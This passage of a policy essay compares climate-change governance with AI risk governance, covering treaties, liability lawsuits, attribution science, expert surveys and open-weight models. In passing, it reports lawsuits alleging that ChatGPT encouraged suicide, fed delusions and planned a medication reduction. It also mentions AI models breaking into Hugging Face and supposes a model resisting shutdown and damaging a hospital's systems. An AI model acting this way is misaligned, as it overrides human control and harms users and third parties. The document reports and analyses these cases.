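The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because members gained from imposing it and outsiders had an affordable way to comply. Barrett warns that severe trade penalties are often not credible because they can also hurt the countries that impose them. If outsiders consider the rules unfair, they may retaliate and start a trade war.

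An AI club would have bargaining power because only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But the United States has restricted chip sales to China for years, and threatening to withhold chips would do little to pressure a country that has learned to manage without many of them. The club could offer to restore supplies in return for inspections, but if the inspections failed, it would have given a rival more computing power.

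The politics are also unfavourable. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Countries that depend on imported AI would be easier to pressure, but they do not train frontier models.

### A scientific panel for AI

Canada and France proposed an AI counterpart to the IPCC in 2018. Cihon and colleagues report that the proposal failed at the G7 in 2019 and moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

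The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) describes it as the work of 96 experts, some of whom expected severe harm within a few years while others thought it was decades away. The UN has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both can advise governments but can't require them to act.

Independent measurements helped the ozone and climate panels persuade governments. Researchers could fly an aircraft through the Antarctic atmosphere or measure carbon dioxide without permission from companies such as DuPont and Exxon. AI labs often hold the most useful evidence about frontier models and decide how much of it outsiders may see. An AI panel would therefore need a legal right to examine the labs' unreleased models and internal records, a right the IPCC never needed with oil companies.

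Even a panel with good evidence cannot lower what it costs companies to accept limits. When DuPont accepted the findings of the 1988 ozone panel, on which one of its own scientists served, it was already developing substitutes that it expected to sell at a profit. The IPCC's reports established that people were warming the planet, but emissions kept rising.

### AI summits and the Paris Call

Perlo compares the international AI summits that governments have held since 2023 with the annual UN climate conferences. The first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, led to the Kyoto Protocol two years later, when scientists were less certain about warming than they are now. Perlo uses this to argue that governments need not wait for experts to agree about AI. But governments did not reach the Paris Agreement until 2015, and its main targets are not binding.

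Climate negotiators return each year to the same commitments because their conferences are held under a 1992 treaty that almost every country has joined. AI summits have no equivalent treaty obliging governments to continue from one summit to the next. The early summits focused on safety, but the February 2025 summit in Paris covered topics from energy use to AI tools for less common languages, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

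Perlo also notes that a few countries control the strongest AI systems, while almost every country emits greenhouse gases. A useful AI agreement could therefore start with far fewer governments than a climate agreement. However, those governments include military rivals, and an agreement that left out either the United States or China would achieve little.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

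Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which agreements that require less attract more members. The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by requiring less of them. The Paris Call also requires little, but it still does not include the two most important governments. It could still be useful if the incident alerts work, because companies can fix a shared weakness faster if they learn about it early.

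Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol and another eight bringing it into force. A framework of general principles might be possible in a year, but binding limits look unlikely, especially while Trump opposes strong regulation.

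### Whether binding rules need a crisis first

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that durable international rules "rarely emerge through foresight alone". The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety agreements, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to tougher international rules for banks. They think an AI crisis may also be necessary before governments accept binding limits.

Their examples show that a crisis can break a deadlock, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. To estimate that, researchers would also have to count the disasters that changed nothing and the rules that were adopted without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. Floods and heatwaves have killed many people without leading to an enforceable climate treaty.

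The ozone case only partly supports the claim. The Antarctic hole frightened the public and helped end the negotiating stalemate, but it was a scientific discovery, not a disaster with thousands of visible victims. The United States had banned most CFC sprays seven years before scientists reported the hole. Regulators could impose that first rule on the basis of predicted harm alone because people could easily live without the sprays.

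For AI, the July attack on Hugging Face was alarming enough to change what executives said, but it has not yet produced a binding international limit. A larger accident might, though governments in a hurry could write bad rules. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, agreeing who may order a model's shutdown, and setting up emergency contacts between governments. These preparations would help after a crisis that people survive and can trace to AI, but not if the first crisis were the extinction that some lab employees fear.

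## Lawsuits and the problem of tracing harm to a company

After an accident, victims can sue the company that harmed them, even if no treaty or regulator had set a limit. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to take care beforehand, much as a Pigouvian tax does.

Suppose a lab is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. Delaying the release to improve the safeguards would cost the lab $30 million and halve the chance of harm. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile for society. If courts always made the lab pay for the harm in full, the delay would be worthwhile for the lab too.

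Courts often fall short of this, for three reasons. Victims have to prove causation, meaning that this company's product caused their loss. If they can prove it only half the time, the delay saves $25 million in expected damages, so the lab releases the model now. In a negligence case, victims generally also have to show foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected harm of this kind. Finally, the company has to be able to pay. If the lab is worth only $4 billion, the delay saves it $20 million, however strong the victims' evidence is.

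### Why ExxonMobil won in New York

In 2018, New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil for misleading shareholders. The state did not have to show that the company's fuel had damaged anything, because the alleged victims were investors. ExxonMobil had told them that it planned for future climate rules by assuming a "proxy cost" of carbon, rising to as much as $80 a ton by 2040. The state claimed the company used lower figures in its own planning, which made its projects look safer than they were.

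Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil in December 2019, after a trial. He accepted that the company had used two measures, one to estimate how climate policy would affect global energy demand and the other to estimate what a particular project would pay for its emissions. The state produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so the ruling does not clear ExxonMobil of misleading the public about climate science. But it shows that a deception suit can fail, even against a company with ExxonMobil's record, if the plaintiff cannot identify a false statement that mattered to the people who heard it.

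### The suits by states and cities

Other states and cities have used the internal documents as evidence in lawsuits over the damage from warming and over what oil companies told the public. Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026) reported in September that governments had been filing such suits for nine years and that none had reached trial. The parties spent much of that time arguing over which courts should hear the cases and which laws should apply.

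The US Supreme Court is now considering one of these arguments. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018. The companies say that only federal law can deal with emissions that cross state and national borders, and a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2021 when it dismissed a suit by New York City. Colorado's Supreme Court rejected the companies' argument in May 2025. According to the National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court’s next term*, the court reasoned that Boulder was suing over deception and the production of fuel and was not directly trying to regulate emissions.

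The justices agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal, and added the question of whether the Court has jurisdiction yet. If it doesn't, the Court could dismiss the appeal without settling whether federal law blocks such suits, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*. The Trump administration has asked the Court to stop Boulder's suit, arguing that the Clean Air Act overrides it. That argument became more awkward in February, when the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been its basis for regulating them under that act.

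At the hearing on 5 October, the justices seemed reluctant to say that the Constitution forbids climate suits but doubted whether the suits could succeed, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*. The Court had not ruled by early December. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, leaving eight justices, and a tie would let Colorado's decision stand. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar suits.

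### From one company's emissions to heat damage

If Boulder gets a trial, it will have to connect the companies' products to its losses. Attribution scientists try to provide evidence for such connections. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) traces damage to individual companies in four steps.

1. They take a company's emissions from a public database, counting both its own operations and the fuel its customers burned.
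2. They simulate the climate with and without those emissions. The difference in global temperature is the company's contribution. They repeat this thousands of times, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds.
3. They estimate how much that contribution intensified extreme heat in each region.
4. They use past data on heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost.

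Suppose a company's emissions made a region's hottest days 0.05°C hotter, and each extra degree on those days costs the region 1% of its annual income. A region with an annual income of $200 billion would lose 0.05% of it, or $100 million, that year.

Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. The range is wide because each step of the estimate adds uncertainty. Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025) reports a total of $28 trillion for all 111 fossil fuel producers in the study. ExxonMobil, Chevron and BP together accounted for $5.34 trillion.

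These figures cover only extreme heat, so they leave out damage from floods or rising seas. A more serious objection is that the simulation removes Chevron's emissions and changes nothing else. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold much of the same oil. The method also provides no way to divide the blame for a tonne of carbon dioxide among the company that produced the fuel, the airline that burned it and the passengers, or to decide when blame begins. A court that held Exxon responsible only for fuel it sold after Black's briefing in 1977 would count fewer emissions.

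Plaintiffs also have to link regional averages to their own losses. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021) describes a dispute over this in *Juliana v. United States*, a suit by young Americans against their government. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth used a "storyline" approach, in which researchers take some circumstances of an extreme event as given and estimate how much warming worsened it. The government's expert replied that Trenberth had failed to connect his conclusions to the plaintiffs' "local circumstances".

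*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) later linked the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers to 213 individual heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. That helps a city that suffered one of those heatwaves, but the city would still have to prove what the extra heat cost it.

Callahan and Mankin call the scientific case for climate liability "closed". They have a good argument that courts can no longer refuse to hear these suits on the grounds that the science is too vague. But a court could accept all their numbers and still find that selling legal fuel was not wrongful. As of May 2025, no climate suit anywhere had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

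### Suits over harm to chatbot users

The largest group of liability suits against an AI lab concerns people who talked to ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation.

Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped Raine's case with 12 others, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

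A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, even if OpenAI was careful. OpenAI says it is a service, in which case the families would have to prove carelessness. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over a teenager's death, but that decision doesn't bind a California court.

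Other suits go beyond suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that a parallel state case made the federal one unnecessary (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

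State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states cite an unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more computing power, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These suits resemble the climate deception cases, but the alleged victims are much easier to identify.

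### Why some AI harms are easier to trace than others

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a dated, written record tied to one user and one company, whereas no such record connects a litre of petrol to a failed harvest. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

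A jury can read in the logs what the chatbot wrote and compare it with what the user did next. That does not settle causation, because suicide usually has several causes and OpenAI can argue that the user was already in danger. Investigators could also trace the Hugging Face break-in, although its victim was an outsider, by following the models' actions through computer records.

Diffuse harms are much harder to trace. A translator who loses her clients can't tell which lab's model replaced her, and each client decided on its own to stop paying her. A voter can't show that synthetic videos from one company's model changed an election. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers may have used a downloaded model, in which case no lab has logs of its use.

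Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proving causation when victims could not identify the company responsible. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, without proving which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer could be liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. This approach was reasonable because every company sold the same drug. It could work for carbon dioxide too, since a tonne from Chevron warms the planet as much as a tonne from BP. But an AI lab with 30% of the market did not necessarily cause 30% of AI-enabled fraud, because its safeguards may be much better or worse than its rivals'. Plaintiffs suing AI labs over harms spread across society may therefore face a harder task than Boulder does.

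### How a lab's warnings count in court

Four nonprofits have tried to avoid the problem by suing before a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, they asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want an order rather than damages, so they don't need to put a price on past harm. However, the state law they chose requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unlawful conduct, which may be difficult for campaign groups to show.

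The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Such warnings make it harder to accuse a lab of hiding the danger, but also harder for the lab to say after an accident that nobody could have foreseen it. If an Anthropic model resisted shutdown and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could cite the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that its models might behave this way.

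Both effects have limits. A lab that is frank about extinction can still mislead parents about a chatbot, which is roughly what the eight states allege. And a general warning does not prove that a lab could foresee a particular crime. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts often ask only whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, so this defence may depend on how broadly the judge defines the harm.

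If plaintiffs start winning lawsuits by citing the labs' own warnings, company lawyers will advise executives to say less about risks. Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53 and the rules for prospectuses, limit how far a lab can follow that advice.

### Damages for near misses and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make labs pay for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. He argues that courts should hold labs liable for certain harms even if the labs were careful. He would also have courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a lab risked a catastrophe. His proposal would require labs to carry insurance.

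Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the lab largely ignores this risk because it could never pay for the disaster. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. If a court would add $5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the lab would expect to pay an extra $100 million (a fiftieth of $5 billion). That equals the expected harm from the disaster, so the lab would have the right incentive to fix the weakness.

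Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone could pay the $5 billion. An insurer would also have reason to inspect the lab and charge it more if its safeguards were poor. But California bars insurers from covering punitive damages, so its legislators would have to change that rule. The nonprofits' complaint also cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

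American courts would probably resist awards of this size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the punitive damages in this example are fifty times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the right award is $50 billion. Larger awards would give labs a stronger reason to hide near misses.

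The main objection to liability is that no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the legal system. Weil proposes collecting them earlier, but this works only if a smaller accident happens first and reveals the danger. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate. Under ordinary rules, OpenAI might owe Hugging Face little more than the cost of repairing the damage. To award more under Weil's proposal, a court would have to judge how close the models came to doing something far worse, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

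## Expert agreement, speed and measurement: how far the two risks differ

A judge deciding how close OpenAI's models came to causing a disaster would need expert witnesses, who would probably disagree. In a climate case, nearly every qualified witness would at least agree that people are warming the planet. This difference in expert agreement is one of several that could stop a lesson about oil companies from applying to AI labs.

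### What climate scientists agree on

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers for *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). About two-thirds of the abstracts gave no position on what causes warming, and 97.1% of the rest attributed it to people. Lynas, Houlton and Perry sampled 3,000 newer papers for *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (2021) and found four that were sceptical.

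Several research groups independently calculate the planet's temperature from weather records, and they find nearly the same trend. This makes the number of papers that agree stronger evidence than it would be if scientists were only repeating one another.

The 97% figure covers only the cause of warming, and scientists agree less about how severe it will be. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4°C, and there is no comparable consensus on the chance that warming will end civilisation. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about outcomes of that kind, so comparing their answers with the 97% figure exaggerates the difference in agreement between the two fields.

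### What AI researchers expect

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest.

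Some researchers object to the questions in AI Impacts' survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part, arguing that they promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings.

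O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities. In mid-2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses, about 4%. They asked respondents what single thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI.

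These results are compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud. They are also more than two years old. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them may want more time to deal with job losses or cyberattacks, so the survey does not show that most expect extinction.

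The choice of respondents can affect the result more than anything else. The researchers who describe the 2023 answers put a slightly reworded version of the question to the audience at a public Harvard event on AI and extinction. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the 2023 figure. Advances in AI and the new wording may explain some of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also more likely to be worried about extinction.

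### How the Delphi study reached its numbers

The 272 specialists whose ratings served as a benchmark for corporate disclosure took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

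The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant roughly more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as usual. They also estimated the chances if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

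| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 16.6% | 7% |

The team recruited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, colleagues' nominations, its own networks and a form on which anyone could volunteer. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) took part. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who choose that career and then volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than the average AI researcher. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so some risks had as few as 34 raters.

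The financial threshold for a "catastrophe" is fairly low. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would total about $100 billion. An expert who added up losses from AI-enabled fraud around the world could expect a catastrophe without imagining any single disaster.

Taken literally, the averages imply an expected total of more than two catastrophes across the 24 risks by 2030 under business as usual. Eighteen risks at 10% each contribute 1.8, and the other six, at 5% or more each, add at least 0.3. This sum is valid even if the risks are linked, although one disaster might count under several headings. If no catastrophe has happened by September 2030 and governments have done little, the panel's estimates will look too pessimistic.

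Anyone can recalculate a temperature trend from the weather records without waiting until 2030, whatever they think of climate policy. Researchers have already tested Exxon's old forecasts against that trend. The Delphi percentages, by contrast, are averages of what people believe, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and another panel might give quite different ones.

A separate panel gave much lower estimates for a much larger disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports AI experts' estimates from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 0.08% and 2% if it progresses slowly. Most of the gap with the Delphi study could come from the threshold, which was about 800 million deaths here and one million in the Delphi study.

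Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. This counts against critics who sometimes dismiss such estimates because they consider specialists poor forecasters. But someone who predicts the next three years well could still be badly wrong about extinction.

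The lack of expert agreement on AI risk makes denial harder to identify from public statements. An oil company that disputes human-caused warming contradicts nearly every specialist, but an AI company that plays down the risk of extinction can find reputable researchers who agree with it. Investigators would therefore depend even more on internal documents. Weitzman argued that even a small chance of climate catastrophe justifies action. This argument is more important for AI, because a consensus like the one on warming may not form in time.

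The Delphi experts agreed much more about who would suffer. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm. This supports the view of AI risk as an externality. Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI concerns a break-in that has already happened, so it doesn't depend on any survey.

### What the public thinks

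Climate policy has been popular for years but has not become strict. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports that 89% of almost 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries wanted their government to do more about warming.

Americans also want action on AI. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. The same month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

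The public is more negative about AI than experts are, but thinks a major disaster is less likely. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the general public gave it a 35% chance and experts gave it 62%. Many people seem to dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with disasters.

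*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI acting against human wishes. The writer thinks climate campaigners lost years by talking about global catastrophe instead of everyday life, and warns AI campaigners not to do the same. This is sensible advice about winning support, but climate policy shows that support is not enough. Nordhaus's point that diffuse public interests lose to concentrated private ones applies equally to AI, especially when one side can raise $125 million for elections in a year.

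### Thirty years of lessons and a 3.6-month doubling time

The planet is warming by roughly 0.2°C per decade, while AI capabilities change noticeably within months. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

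If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. Estimates since 2019 had put the doubling time at about seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. These are mostly software tasks, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. But a safety rule that refers to what today's models can do may be out of date before a legislature finishes debating it.

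Most climate institutions work far more slowly. The Kyoto Protocol came into force more than seven years after governments adopted it. Britain's emissions reporting law took effect in 2013, and Downar and colleagues published their study of its results in 2021. Boulder sued in 2018 and still has no trial date. If METR's trend continued for seven years, time horizons would double 23 times. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but it gives some idea of how much could change while a treaty waits for ratification.

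Even so, legislators can use today the lessons that took thirty years to learn from climate policy: voluntary targets did little, companies shifted emissions to exempt plants, and the EU issued too many permits. AI's speed is a much bigger problem for remedies that rely on trial and error. An AI treaty that tightened in stages, as the Montreal Protocol did, might never reach its second stage. Rules that tighten automatically, or that a regulator can change within weeks, are more valuable for AI than they were for CFCs.

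Speed also changes the incentives of the people in charge. According to Resources, the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear a catastrophe within several years. If a company discounts the future at 5% a year, a $100 loss counts as about $9 today if it is fifty years away, and about $78 if it is five years away. An Exxon executive in 1980 could expect to retire long before the worst damage, whereas the head of an AI lab who believes the warnings expects to still be in charge when the catastrophe happens. This is a good reason to doubt that AI labs will behave as oil companies did, at least over disasters that would harm the labs too.

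### One unit for carbon and none for AI

The IPCC's 2021 report estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The world emits around 40 billion tonnes a year, so each year's emissions add about 0.018°C. A government can therefore choose a temperature limit, work out how much carbon dioxide is left to emit, and divide that amount among industries.

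AI risk can't be calculated in the same way. METR's time horizon is one of the clearest measures of capability, but no formula converts hours of software work into a chance of disaster. The risk also depends on safeguards, which may be strong in the model with the longest horizon and absent in a weaker one. METR also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so even the capability estimates are becoming less reliable.

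Records of past accidents help only a little in measuring AI risk. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm (Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Insurers could use a similar list of car crashes to price the risk of future ones. But Saeri and colleagues argue that AI systems change too quickly for past incidents to predict future harm well, and many of the possible harms have not happened yet.

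Carbon taxes, tradable permits and damages in proportion to market share all depend on a common unit of measurement, so these climate remedies transfer worst to AI. But regulators oversee aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations without such a unit. They require tests, inspect manufacturers and investigate accidents, and a regulator could do the same with AI labs. Liability for a traceable accident doesn't require a common unit either, because the court has to measure only the damage from that accident.

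### How many companies a law has to reach

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be the easier problem because it involves a handful of frontier labs rather than billions of emitters. That contrast depends on comparing the users of fossil fuels with the producers of AI. Carbon Majors, a database run by the think tank InfluenceMap, traces more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2023 to 36 producers. AI also has over a billion users, some of whom will misuse it.

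Still, there are fewer labs than the 36 companies, many of which belong to governments that would have to regulate themselves. Having only a handful of labs makes inspections cheaper and a joint slowdown easier to arrange. But it doesn't make the labs honest, so the lessons about promises and disclosure remain just as useful.

The number of frontier AI developers may not stay small. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts about who will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. A few actors was the answer of 46%, while 54% expected dozens of countries and other groups. The first group generally assumes that progress will continue to require enormous computing power, and the second that new methods or chips will make frontier AI cheap to develop. If the second group is right, a law aimed at a few large companies will work for only a few years.

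### Substitutes and the cost of waiting

Clean energy has made climate policy much easier. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. A country can now replace a coal plant with clean energy, often without paying more. No safe alternative to a frontier model is equally capable, so there is little reason to hope that labs will switch to a safer product as DuPont did.

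However, limiting AI development does not require a substitute in the way that closing a coal plant does. If a lab delays its next model, customers can keep using the current one. They lose the improvement, but specialised tools, such as software that predicts protein shapes, can provide some of it without a more capable general-purpose model.

The improvement could be very valuable. The climate campaigner's essay notes that nobody expected fossil fuels to cure cancer, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers think AI's benefits at least match its risks. If a new model would speed up medicine enough to save 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 50,000 more deaths. If the danger is a disaster that kills a million people, the delay has to cut its probability by five percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. That is about a quarter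 of the Delphi experts' estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, a cut of less than a thousandth of a percentage point is enough.

Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how seriously one takes the risk of extinction, the question on which experts agree least. But some safeguards take little time, such as telling a victim about a break-in or keeping bioweapons filters switched on, so the benefits of AI don't justify neglecting them.

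### Military rivalry

A better AI model might give a country a military advantage, whereas carbon emissions give it none, even if cheap fuel helps its factories. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, 73% rated intelligence analysis as a promising area for AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's view of a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

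Climate clubs and shared funds are poor models for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because military rivals may want to stay ahead of each other as well as to free ride, and no trade concession makes up for losing a war. Arms control is a closer model because it relies on inspections between rivals who don't trust each other.

The rivalry does not rule out an agreement. In the IST survey, 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control permanently within ten years, a danger that both countries would share. Climate campaigners misjudged China, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. China refused binding targets for years, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. But it built this industry partly because it could sell the panels, and AI safety offers no export market of that size.

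### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and remove its safeguards. Chinese companies make the strongest of these models, which are some months behind the best American ones. The availability of these models limits what a pact among a few leading labs can achieve.

Suppose the best downloadable model is eight months behind the leading labs' models and keeps improving at its usual pace. If the leading labs pause for a year, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model after eight months, and the developers of downloadable models will be ahead for the last four. Those developers might also slow down if they depend on copying the leading labs, which would make the pause more effective. A pact to pause can still give safety researchers more time, but how much depends on companies that didn't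 sign it.

Climate policy has a similar problem when factories move to countries without a carbon price. Tariffs can partly solve that problem, but they are little use against a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute quoted in the campaigner's essay, argue that controlling development becomes less practical as developers multiply, and that societies should also prepare for the harm. For many years, climate campaigners treated such preparation as surrender, which held back flood defences and heat plans. Hospitals and power companies can start strengthening their computer systems now, whatever the labs agree.

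Any safety test the law requires for a downloadable model also has to come before the developer publishes the weights. A government can close an oil well and stop the next barrel from reaching customers, but it cannot recall a model after a million people have copied it.
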